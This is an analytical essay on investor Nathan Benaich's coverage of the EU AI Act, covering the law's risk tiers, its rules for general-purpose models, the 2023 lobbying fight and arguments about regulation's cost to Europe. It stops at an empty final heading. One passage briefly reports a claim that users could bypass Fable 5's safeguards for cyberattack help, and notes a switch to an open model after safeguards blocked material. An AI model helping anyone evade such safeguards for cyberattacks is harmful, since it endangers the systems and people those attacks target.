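# Nathan Benaich on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

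## Who Nathan Benaich is and what the EU AI Act requires

Nathan Benaich is a venture capital investor and the founder of Air Street Capital, which backs young AI companies in Europe and the United States. Many people know him better for the *State of AI Report*, a free slide deck on AI research, industry, politics and safety that he has edited every year since 2018. The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The report covered the law through those years, and Benaich and his co-authors became more critical of it. They complain that Europe writes rules for AI faster than it builds an AI industry.

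### The investor and his report

Benaich studied biology at Williams College in Massachusetts before taking a doctorate in cancer research at Cambridge. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) traces his interest in AI to that doctorate and says that since 2013 he has invested in companies that build or apply AI. He also runs an annual conference, the Research and Applied AI Summit, and a project on how universities turn research into companies.

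Each edition of the *State of AI Report* has sections on research, industry, politics and safety, and ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. European regulation belongs to the politics section, and the report's predictions have been less accurate on politics than overall. On the reference page that Benaich keeps for the report, 53% of the 59 graded predictions from 2018 to 2024 count as outright hits, but only 38% of those on geopolitics do.

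For the 2026 edition of the deck, Benaich advertised for a research assistant, offering up to $3,000 for about 30 days' work. The assistant would research developments, build charts and slides, check facts and coordinate peer review. People who work on AI in companies and universities review the slides before publication.

Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, co-authored the State of AI Report from 2018 to 2022. The reference page oversimplifies in calling Benaich the "sole author" since then. The team slide in *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023) names three colleagues from Air Street, and Benaich thanked all three for their help in producing the report in his launch letter, *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (Air Street Press, 2023). One of them is Alex Chalmers, the firm's platform lead, who had earlier advised technology companies, including AI labs, at the consultancy Milltown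 Partners. *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) lists them both under "About the authors".

Quotations attributed to Benaich on the AI Act may not all be his own words. He signed the launch letters, which are in the first person, so the opinions in them are his. He edited the 2023 and 2024 decks and published them under his name, but Chalmers, whose background would suit him to the politics section, may have drafted the slides about Brussels. The credits cover each deck as a whole, so they don't show who wrote which slide. Benaich can also be the publisher of an essay from Air Street Press, the firm's publishing arm, without being its author.

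He also has money at stake. Air Street puts between $500,000 and $10 million into a company with each investment, and the firm's web page for its *State of AI Report* has carried a banner announcing a third fund of $232 million. Benaich profits when the AI companies he backs grow in value, and regulation that raises their costs or delays their products can reduce those profits. Air Street Capital's *About the State of AI* describes the report as "independent", in contrast to vendor-sponsored reports, but the publisher still invests in the industry that the report covers. His financial interest is a good reason to check his criticism against the text of the law, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

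### Four tiers for uses of AI

Most of the Act is product-safety law. Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, two American law professors, explain in Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that its core comes from the regime Europe already applies to physical products, under which a manufacturer has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The Act extends this to AI systems and sorts them by how much harm their use could do. The European Commission describes four levels:

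- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these uses. An example is social scoring, where a system rates people on their behaviour and the rating leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment.
- High risk. Companies may sell these systems if they meet strict requirements. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is in this tier.
- Transparency risk. The main duty is disclosure: a chatbot's users should know that they are talking to a machine.
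- Minimal risk. The Act adds no rules here. Spam filters are an example, and the Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in this tier.

Most of the product rules apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, education, credit or border control. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing law already requires an outside body to assess, as with some lifts and medical devices. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documentation, and provide for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system in a listed area is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

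The tiers depend on what a system is for. That works for CV-sorting software, but the same large language model can be used in a spam filter, a chatbot and a hiring tool, and its developer may not know about any of them. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for the models, after a fight over how far those rules should go.

### The rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, in the words of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), is one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that other companies can build into their own products. Earlier debate used the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. Article 53 gives every developer of such a model four main duties:

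1. Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the developer trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and hand this over when the authorities ask. The main authority is the AI Office, a body within the Commission.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data.
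4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The current official version, the European Commission's *Article 53*, states the four duties exactly as lawmakers wrote them in 2024.

The Act places more duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", its label for the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

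Developers in either group can show that they comply by following the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Those who don't follow it have to convince the Commission by other means.

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), published the day the Act entered into force, counts 25 requirements in the rules for models. Most are duties to pass information to governments or to companies further down the chain, and only the training summary goes to the public. For a developer whose model poses no systemic risk, the copyright policy is the only requirement that goes beyond disclosing information. A small model developer therefore mostly faces paperwork, and the demanding technical work starts with systemic risk. The four researchers, all at Stanford, had put forward their own proposal during the negotiations, which included more public disclosure.

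#### How the 10^25 threshold works

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as evaluation results and the number of users. A developer that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment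 after six months.

According to the estimates that Bommasani and colleagues used, eight models from seven developers exceeded the threshold in August 2024. The French company Mistral was the only European developer among them. That count is now out of date because training runs have grown a great deal. The European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25 but requires the Commission to adjust it when technology makes that necessary. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

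#### Open models and fines

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties (documentation for authorities and information for downstream companies) and from the requirement to have an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use, under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Publishing the weights under a restrictive licence may not be enough. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

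The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, are for banned uses. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3%. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for model developers, €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches.

Article 99, which covers banned uses and high-risk systems, caps fines on small companies, including start-ups, at the lower of the two figures. Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose models, has no such clause. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 over a high-risk system, but in principle up to €15 million as the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so the maximum is unlikely in practice.

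### Which of Benaich's companies the model rules could reach

In his 2026 launch letter, Benaich names Black Forest Labs, Wayve and Sereact among his investments. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generation models, is the most likely of the three to count as a model developer under the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model by how many tasks it can do, whatever its output, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives large generative models as the typical example. Image models could therefore qualify, even though the Commission's short rule of thumb mentions the ability to generate language, along with more than 10^23 operations of training. If the company's models do qualify and stay below the systemic-risk line, it must meet the four basic duties, or only two of them for a model that it releases on properly open terms.

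The Act could apply to Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving technology, because it covers any company that places a model on the EU market. But Article 2 leaves cars almost entirely to existing vehicle-approval law, although the Council of the EU's plain-language guide, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists autonomous driving as high-risk. The Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Wayve also builds GAIA-4, a model that turns recorded drives into simulations. It looks too specialised to be general-purpose, though nobody can be sure until a regulator gives its opinion.

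Sereact makes AI for robots. The Act's 2024 text lists machinery among the products that can put an AI system in the high-risk tier, so the Act is more likely to regulate Sereact as a maker of products than as a developer of models. But Benaich expects broader training to make robots much more adaptable, and a robot model that could do enough different tasks might eventually fit the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

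His financial interests are mixed, because the Act also benefits some start-ups. Many build on models that someone else trained, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) counts as creating a new model. Under the Act, large developers must give these companies information about the models they rely on, and the companies can complain to the AI Office if they think a developer has broken the rules.

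### The timetable as enacted

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to apply in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products were due to start on 2 August 2027. Lawmakers have since postponed both high-risk dates.

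## From draft to passage: the report's account and the lobbying over general-purpose models

Benaich and Hogarth first covered the Act in *State of AI Report 2021*, a few months after the Commission proposed it. They gave it three slides and, in the headline of the first, called the EU "the first (and heavy handed) mover in AI regulation".

They thought the proposal was "a step in the right direction", but reported that many people felt the EU was rushing to regulate technical matters that even scientists didn't understand. Fairness, interpretability and robustness were still open research problems, so any assessment of a high-risk system would be flawed. They also reported a suggestion from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, that software sold to businesses should face lighter rules than software sold to consumers.

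Their cost figures came from the Commission, which estimated that compliance would cost 17% of the value of a typical AI system each year. If the rules covered 10% of systems, the total would be between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025. Taking 17% of that 10% gives 1.7% of the value of all AI systems, so compliance would be expensive for a company with a high-risk product but would cost the industry as a whole relatively little.

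None of these slides mentions general-purpose models, although the same part of the deck has several slides on open alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-3. The Commission had sorted AI by use, and Benaich and Hogarth didn't ask what would happen to a model with no particular use.

A year later, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) covered procedure in two slides of *State of AI Report 2022* and gave no verdict. They expected the Act to take effect in the second half of 2023, a year too early. They also missed a dispute already under way over a French proposal to extend the Act to general-purpose AI. According to ITIF's *Should the EU Regulate General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2022), supporters thought this was the only way to make later high-risk applications safe, while opponents thought it would cover many systems not intended for high-risk uses.

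ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the 2022 edition, and the next edition, which Benaich published in October 2023, covered models much more extensively. It divided governments into three groups. The UK and India relied on existing laws. The EU and China were "leading the pack" in passing AI-specific laws, with "especially stringent measures around foundation models". The US and Canada were somewhere in between and risked pleasing no one.

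The EU and China both chose new legislation, but the contents were very different. The slide lists censorship requirements, a bar on anonymous accounts and the registration of algorithms for China, and nothing comparable for the EU. It also describes the European rules in the present tense, as if developers already had to carry out risk assessments and publish summaries of copyrighted training data. In October 2023 these requirements were only Parliament's negotiating position.

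That deck is neutral in tone and includes some doubt about whether the British approach would survive. Benaich gave his own opinion in Air Street Press' *2023 review*, a letter he signed alone in January 2024. Among the firm's essays of the past year, he listed a defence of the UK's approach that also explained "why we felt the EU Act was a retrograde move". The 2021 deck has both the rudest label and the only praise, so the decks didn't become steadily harsher in these years. The firm took its harder line in its essays.

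By then, Benaich had a financial interest in the outcome. The same letter lists Adept, an American start-up that had released open models, among Air Street's investments. Parliament's rules could have applied to Adept if it offered its models in Europe.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with overwhelming support according to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University. It wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, and Bommasani and colleagues found that it treated them all alike, regardless of model size. Parliament wanted more public disclosure than the final law requires, but its maximum fines were lower, at €10 million or 2% of turnover.

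Two young European companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, objected. Researchers from Meta and Google had founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and it had only 22 employees. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, handled its lobbying. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, lobbied in Berlin.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, set out the main argument in a November 2023 statement, which Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted. Mensch compared foundation models to engines and to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. He described language models as a more abstract tool for programming computers and wrote that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". He concluded that lawmakers should regulate what people do with models.

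This argument is reasonable up to a point, since a bad hiring tool does harm when somebody uses it to hire. But a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model can't see what data went into the model, and often can't fix the faults it finds. If the law covered only uses, that company would have duties that only the model's developer could meet. The analogy with C doesn't deal with this problem. Requiring developers to give information to the companies that build on their models would solve much of it, and that is most of what the final law requires of smaller developers.

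The other argument was that the Act could threaten the survival of European AI companies. In October 2023, O said the Act "could kill Mistral" or allow it to grow, depending on the law's final form, VentureBeat reported. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, worried that Europe might end up with the best regulation but no companies.

France had changed its position since 2022, when it proposed covering general-purpose AI. O, who was still a minister then, had said that Europe needed more regulation even if its rules ended up different from America's. Mistral didn't exist yet, which fits the view that the company changed the government's position. But ChatGPT also came out only late that year, and it gave governments a new reason to want their own AI industry.

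The talks broke down on 9 November 2023, at a meeting of a Council technical committee. France, Germany and Italy led the opposition to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* attributes the three governments' reversal to pressure from national AI companies. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, also described their rejection of the rules as unexpected.

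By late November there were three positions:

- Parliament wanted the same binding duties for every developer of a foundation model.
- Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. France and Germany opposed this too, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.
- France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in the words of their joint position as quoted in LUMSA's *News on foundation models (e.g., ChatGPT)*. The law firm behind Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* describes this as a voluntary mechanism, which seems closer to the truth.

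The deal that negotiators reached late on 8 December was closest to Spain's proposal. It imposed some transparency duties on every developer and more on developers of "high-impact" models. Open models got broad exemptions unless they posed a systemic risk.

People disagreed at once about who had won. VentureBeat thought Mistral had succeeded, because of the exemptions for open models. A lecture that CAIML, a research centre in Vienna, put online that month has a slide headed "Success in spite of fierce lobbying!" The French government seems to have been dissatisfied. According to Powell Tate's *AI Policy Pulse* (2024), President Macron was still threatening in January 2024 to block the Act to get softer rules for foundation models. The three governments had softened Parliament's text but had not achieved their main demand, which was to get rid of binding rules.

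Benaich and Chalmers signed Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter December 2023* (2023) two days after the deal. Benaich had hired Chalmers that August to work on policy for Air Street and its companies. They wrote that negotiators had apparently agreed on a tiered approach before France, Germany and Italy proposed removing the rules for foundation models altogether. "Cynics" thought this was because France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, they wrote, without saying whether they agreed. They also pointed readers to an argument between O and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, and remarked that there was "little love lost" between the two.

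They expected some mixture of size, capabilities and performance to decide which models faced the tougher rules. This described the law well, though nobody had published its text yet. Two months later, Air Street Press' *State of AI newsletter February 2024* (2024) reported that France's "planned last stand" had collapsed and predicted "extensive jostling" over how to interpret the rules.

### Whether the start-ups served Big Tech

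Mistral and Aleph Alpha presented themselves as Europe's chance to keep up with American and Chinese companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, argued that they had in fact helped the American companies. It published this argument shortly before Parliament's final vote on 13 March 2024.

According to the group, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next.

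In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should cover applications, not models, and the German government adopted that position.

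O's role drew particular criticism. When he left office, France's transparency authority forbade him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his stake in Mistral earned him €23 million, and says French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

The claim about Big Tech depends on what happened afterwards. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which included a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had been preparing the partnership during the negotiations. He reported that many participants had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

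There is strong evidence that the start-ups had unusual access, but little that they were working for anyone else. Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules, and Microsoft had less need to make the argument once somebody else was making it. Microsoft's €15 million investment was also small compared with the $415 million that Mistral raised from investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia within days of the December deal. The campaigners have a stronger case about effects than about intentions, because an exemption for all foundation models would have helped Google and OpenAI at least as much as Mistral.

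Both companies were content with the result. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called the current version "fine", which suggests that neither expected the law to kill his company. Corporate Europe Observatory treats their satisfaction as evidence that the companies captured the process. It could also mean that the remaining duties are moderate, and the quotations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

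### Slide 156

By October 2024 the Act was in force, and Benaich and Chalmers gave its passage one slide in that year's deck, number 156. The headline says that the Act "finally passes into law, following frantic last-minute lobbying". There are four main claims underneath:

1. Parliament passed the Act after "an intensive Franco-German influence campaign to weaken certain provisions".
2. France and Germany secured tiered rules for foundation models, with a basic set for all of them and more for those "deployed in a sensitive environment".
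3. A "full-on ban" on facial recognition became a weaker one that lets law enforcement use it.
4. Industry is concerned, but the details are still open, and it can influence them "if it engages constructively".

The first claim is true but omits Italy and the companies. Benaich and Chalmers knew about the companies, having named Mistral and Aleph Alpha in their newsletter ten months earlier. Someone who read only the slide would think that two governments had lobbied Brussels only on their own behalf.

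The second claim wrongly attributes tiering to France and Germany. Spain had proposed it, and France and Germany had opposed it because they wanted no binding rules for models. The slide is partly defensible, since two tiers were easier on small developers than Parliament's single set of duties, and pressure from Paris and Berlin may have helped bring that about. But the newsletter had correctly placed the agreement on tiers before the revolt.

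The other error concerns the upper tier, which the law assigns by a model's capabilities and training compute, regardless of where the model is deployed. Suppose a hospital buys a tool for sorting emergency patients, built on a small language model. The tool is a high-risk system and its maker has to meet the product rules, but the model's developer has only the basic duties. The developer of a model above the threshold has the extra duties even if customers use it only to write poems.

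The slide seems to confuse high-risk systems with models that pose systemic risk. The 2023 deck had distinguished them, explaining that most of the Act regulates AI according to its intended use and that foundation models had separate rules. The mistake matters because Mistral and Aleph Alpha had asked for regulation by use, and a reader of slide 156 would think they had got it.

The slide's account of facial recognition is right if the comparison is with Parliament's position of June 2023, which had no exceptions for live use in public places. The Commission's original draft already had some. The slide's phrase "allow its use by law enforcement" makes the exceptions in the final Act sound broader than they are. The Act still bans the police from using live facial recognition in public in most cases. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent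 threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority.

The advice to industry was sound, because the Act left a great deal to later guidance, technical standards and the code of practice, and companies could take part in writing them. Corporate Europe Observatory had noticed the same thing in March, and worried that companies with privileged access would use the vague wording to weaken the rules further. Benaich's deck instead treats the openness of the rules as an opportunity for business. The same edition forecast that implementation would be softer than expected.

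### Whom the compromise reached

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the computing threshold. Bommasani and colleagues counted eight that August:

| Developer | Models above 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B |
| ByteDance | MegaScale |
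| Inflection | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 |

Some of these models came out after March, but Inflection had announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, so the campaigners' figure was probably too low even when they published it. The August count is also uncertain, because it relies on estimates of training compute by the research group Epoch, and the Commission hadn't officially classified any of the models.

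Five of the seven developers were American and one was Chinese, so the upper tier did apply mainly to the large foreign companies that the European start-ups wanted to catch. But Mistral was in it too, and publishing Llama's weights hadn't kept Meta out.

Mistral might have avoided the Act's extra duties under the test that the Stanford researchers proposed in December 2023. They proposed sorting models mainly by their demonstrated impact on the market, which would favour a new company with few customers. The Act sorts them first by compute, which a well-funded start-up can buy within months. On these estimates, Mistral would face the same extra duties as Google and OpenAI, while Aleph Alpha, which had no model on the list, would have only the basic ones.

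## The argument that the rules hold Europe back, and the replies

Between 2024 and 2026, Benaich and his co-writers made three complaints about European rules: Europeans get new AI products late, companies abandon projects because they don't know what the law requires, and Europe regulates an industry it hasn't built. The AI Act is partly to blame for the second problem, but much less so for the other two.

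### Products that arrived late

On slide 157 of the 2024 deck, Benaich and Chalmers wrote that the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had left American labs "struggling to adapt their services". Their examples were that Anthropic's chatbot Claude didn't reach European users until May 2024, that Meta wouldn't offer Europeans its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), and that Apple was delaying Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features.

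For Apple, they blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest technology platforms. They gave no separate reason for Claude or for Meta's models. In the newsletter that launched the deck, *The State of AI Report 2024* (2024), Benaich wrote more bluntly that American labs were struggling as Europe "motors ahead on regulation", and that this was why Claude had come so late.

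The dates make the AI Act an unlikely cause. None of its duties applied in October 2024, and those on models were almost ten months away. Anthropic launched Claude in Europe two months after Parliament passed the Act. If fear of the Act had kept the company out, the vote should have made it more reluctant to launch. Staying out wouldn't have helped Anthropic either, because models already on the market when the duties on models began got extra time to comply.

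Privacy law is a better explanation for the delays than the AI Act because it has applied since 2018. Even Garicano, who calls for the Act's repeal in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, writes that Meta cited data protection and Apple cited the Digital Markets Act. The reason for Claude's delay remains unproven.

Companies can also hold products back because of duties they expect later. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, thinks that technology firms have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act, but gives no examples. Softening the AI Act would not resolve Apple's dispute over the Digital Markets Act, though customers waiting for a product may not care which law is responsible.

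### Abandoned prototypes and slow supercomputers

In mid-2025 Air Street Press published an essay written by Max Cutler, an independent writer, and edited by Benaich. Cutler mainly argues that the Act will probably be obsolete before it fully applies, but he also argues that it is already doing damage. His main source for this is Matthias Fuchs, who runs a Berlin agency that automates work for German companies. Fuchs estimates that about 60% of the prototypes his agency has built for mid-sized German firms "have never left the lab". He says that potential clients are so unsure about the Act that they ban language models such as ChatGPT completely.

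This is one businessman's estimate about his own clients. Cutler doesn't report how many prototypes there were, or how many would have failed anyway. Companies drop prototypes for many ordinary reasons, and a client who has lost interest may blame the law to be polite.

A complete ban on ChatGPT also goes far beyond what the Act required. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce, covers the rules for ordinary office use. If employees use ChatGPT to translate or to write advertisements, the Commission's guidance is that the company should inform them of specific risks, such as invented answers. Failing to do so isn't on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million. Fuchs's clients seem to have misunderstood the law, though a misunderstanding can still end a project.

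Cutler's other source, Warsaw researcher Neo Christopher Chung, explains how this can happen. He says most people are waiting "because no one has told them what to do and how to comply".

Cutler's longest example is EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers. He writes that researchers can wait up to six months for computing time while their applications go through administrative checks, technical assessment, peer review, a committee and the governing board. Successful applicants then have to report on their energy and resource use.

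A reader replied under the essay that he had found getting computing time much easier. He said that as a doctoral student with almost no publications, he spent a couple of hours on the paperwork for LUMI, one of these supercomputers, and received 200,000 GPU hours within two weeks. His group has since had five or six projects there, with no reporting beyond an acknowledgement in its papers.

Both accounts may be accurate. Cutler's notes mostly cite documents for "Extreme Scale Access", EuroHPC's route for very large projects, and the student probably used a route for smaller projects. Even if each chip continuously performed 10^15 operations a second, 200,000 chip-hours would provide about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. That is generous for a doctoral student but far too little for a company that wants to train a leading model. EuroHPC's admission procedure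 is separate from the AI Act, so this is a complaint about European bureaucracy in general.

Cutler proposes four reforms:

1. Cut administrative burdens and shorten approval times.
2. Give one independent EU-level body the power to enforce the rules, so that countries don't apply them differently.
3. Replace compliance mandates and penalties with incentives.
4. Hand resource-heavy projects such as EuroHPC to private operators or cloud partnerships.

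The second reform is the most useful, and it would give Brussels more power. Garicano counts more than 55 organisations that will help enforce the Act, and Meyers warns that a data protection authority and a product safety authority may interpret the same principle very differently. The third reform is too vague to assess, because Cutler doesn't say what companies would receive or what would happen to one that sold a dangerous system. None of the four reforms changes a particular article of the Act.

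### What companies say about cost and uncertainty

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) has better evidence than Cutler's for his claim about uncertainty. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups, and then held a workshop. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it.

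Like Fuchs, several companies said that clients hesitate to buy AI systems for fear of breaking the law later, and that some developers avoid high-risk products. Carsten Kraus, one of the interviewees, gave the example of a small manufacturer that wants a machine to stop when a camera detects alarm on the operator's face. He said people at many client meetings had no idea whether the EU allowed such things. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes recruitment software, also reported strong hesitation but said deals were still closing.

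Others complained that the Act duplicates existing rules. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules it already follows. On that estimate, most of the extra cost comes from documenting the same work twice, which lawmakers could fix without lowering any standard.

Two interviewees said the Act was around a thousand pages long, but the official English text has 144. Exaggerations like this suggest that the Act's reputation is part of the problem. Yet most interviewees supported its aims, and the software company SAP said it preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Hacker and colleagues chose interviewees to cover a range of views, so the study can't show how common each view is.

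Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, has asked companies why they don't use AI. Its figures for 2025 look very different depending on which companies one counts:

| Reason for not using AI | Share of non-users that had considered it |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 53% |
| AI not useful to the company | 18% |

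The AI Council at BCCI points out that only 11% of companies with ten or more employees were in this group, so the 54% who mentioned legal uncertainty make up about 6% of all these companies. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports similarly low percentages by company size. Among large companies, 8.1% mentioned unclear legal consequences, 10.3% a lack of expertise and 5.5% cost.

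The higher figures are more relevant here, because companies that never considered AI can't have decided against it because of the law. By those figures, legal uncertainty is a common obstacle, though less common than a lack of skills. But Eurostat didn't ask which law worried companies, so it could be the AI Act, copyright, liability or privacy law. The share citing legal uncertainty also rose by only about one percentage point from 2024 to 2025, the year in which the first parts of the Act began to apply.

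AI use varies widely across the EU under the same law. In 2025, 55% of large EU companies used at least one AI technology, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees. The EU average was 20%, but in Romania the figure was 5%. The Act may be harder on small companies, which have fewer lawyers, but it can't explain why Romania is so far below the average.

Nobody has good figures on what the Act itself costs. The closest is a European Investment Bank survey (EIB 2025), which estimates that companies spend 1.1% of turnover on complying with regulation of every kind, and small and medium-sized ones up to 1.8%. The Act can account for only part of that. Its most expensive rules, those for high-risk systems, haven't started to apply, so any figure for their cost is still a forecast.

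### A rule book without an industry

In June 2026 Benaich made a broader argument in response to a US government order. The order required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company complied by switching both models off for every customer. Officials were acting on a claim that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed the claim, calling it narrow and unproven.

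The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Access began to return the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

Benaich wrote his essay, Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, a week after the order, when nobody knew how long it would last. He argues that Europe's hospitals, banks and defence ministries increasingly depend on American models, and that one directive can cut them all off at once. He expects countries without a leading model to fall further behind every month because AI is starting to improve itself.

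Benaich responds to the objection that regulation is also a kind of power by saying that "a rule book is not a substitute for the thing it governs". He then overstates the point when he writes, "You cannot regulate, or be cut off from, an industry you do not have." Europe regulates American labs that sell there, and he was writing because Europe had just been cut off from an industry it didn't have.

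The narrower claim is right, however. The AI Act can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't make a company supply one or overrule the US government. European regulators have influence over American companies only while those companies are willing and able to sell there.

Benaich doesn't think Europe can match American spending. He writes that "the goal is not parity, it is leverage". He means that a country needs a credible model of its own, on its own soil, so that it can survive losing access to the best models and can negotiate as a country that has an alternative.

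He recommends three changes:

- Governments should be demanding early customers for AI. He also praises the "sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016, where start-ups could test products on real customers under supervision, and says it helped make London Europe's fintech capital.
- Companies should build and hold their own models and computing power where it matters most, since a thin product on top of an American model leaves them with nothing if the supplier withdraws.
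- Universities should stop trying to extract so much value from the companies that their researchers found. This would also help investors in such companies, including Benaich.

None of this requires the EU to repeal or weaken the AI Act. Benaich calls the instinct to govern AI "right". His favourite example is a regulator's work, and the Act obliges member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

Benaich is less convincing on open models, which he dismisses as either Chinese or behind the frontier. A model behind the frontier can still make a cutoff survivable, and Washington can't switch off a copy that a hospital already runs on its own computers. For example, he reports in his 2026 launch letter that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an attack on itself, commercial American models wouldn't help because their safeguards blocked the material. The company used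 a Chinese open model instead. As he says, depending on Chinese developers for later versions would still be a risk.

By the time of that letter, he had also widened his idea of leverage beyond the European model he wanted in June. In the letter he suggests that Europe could bargain with land that has a power supply and data centre capacity, if it can lower its energy prices and solve its planning permission problems. He doesn't mention the AI Act there.

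### How much of the lag the rules explain

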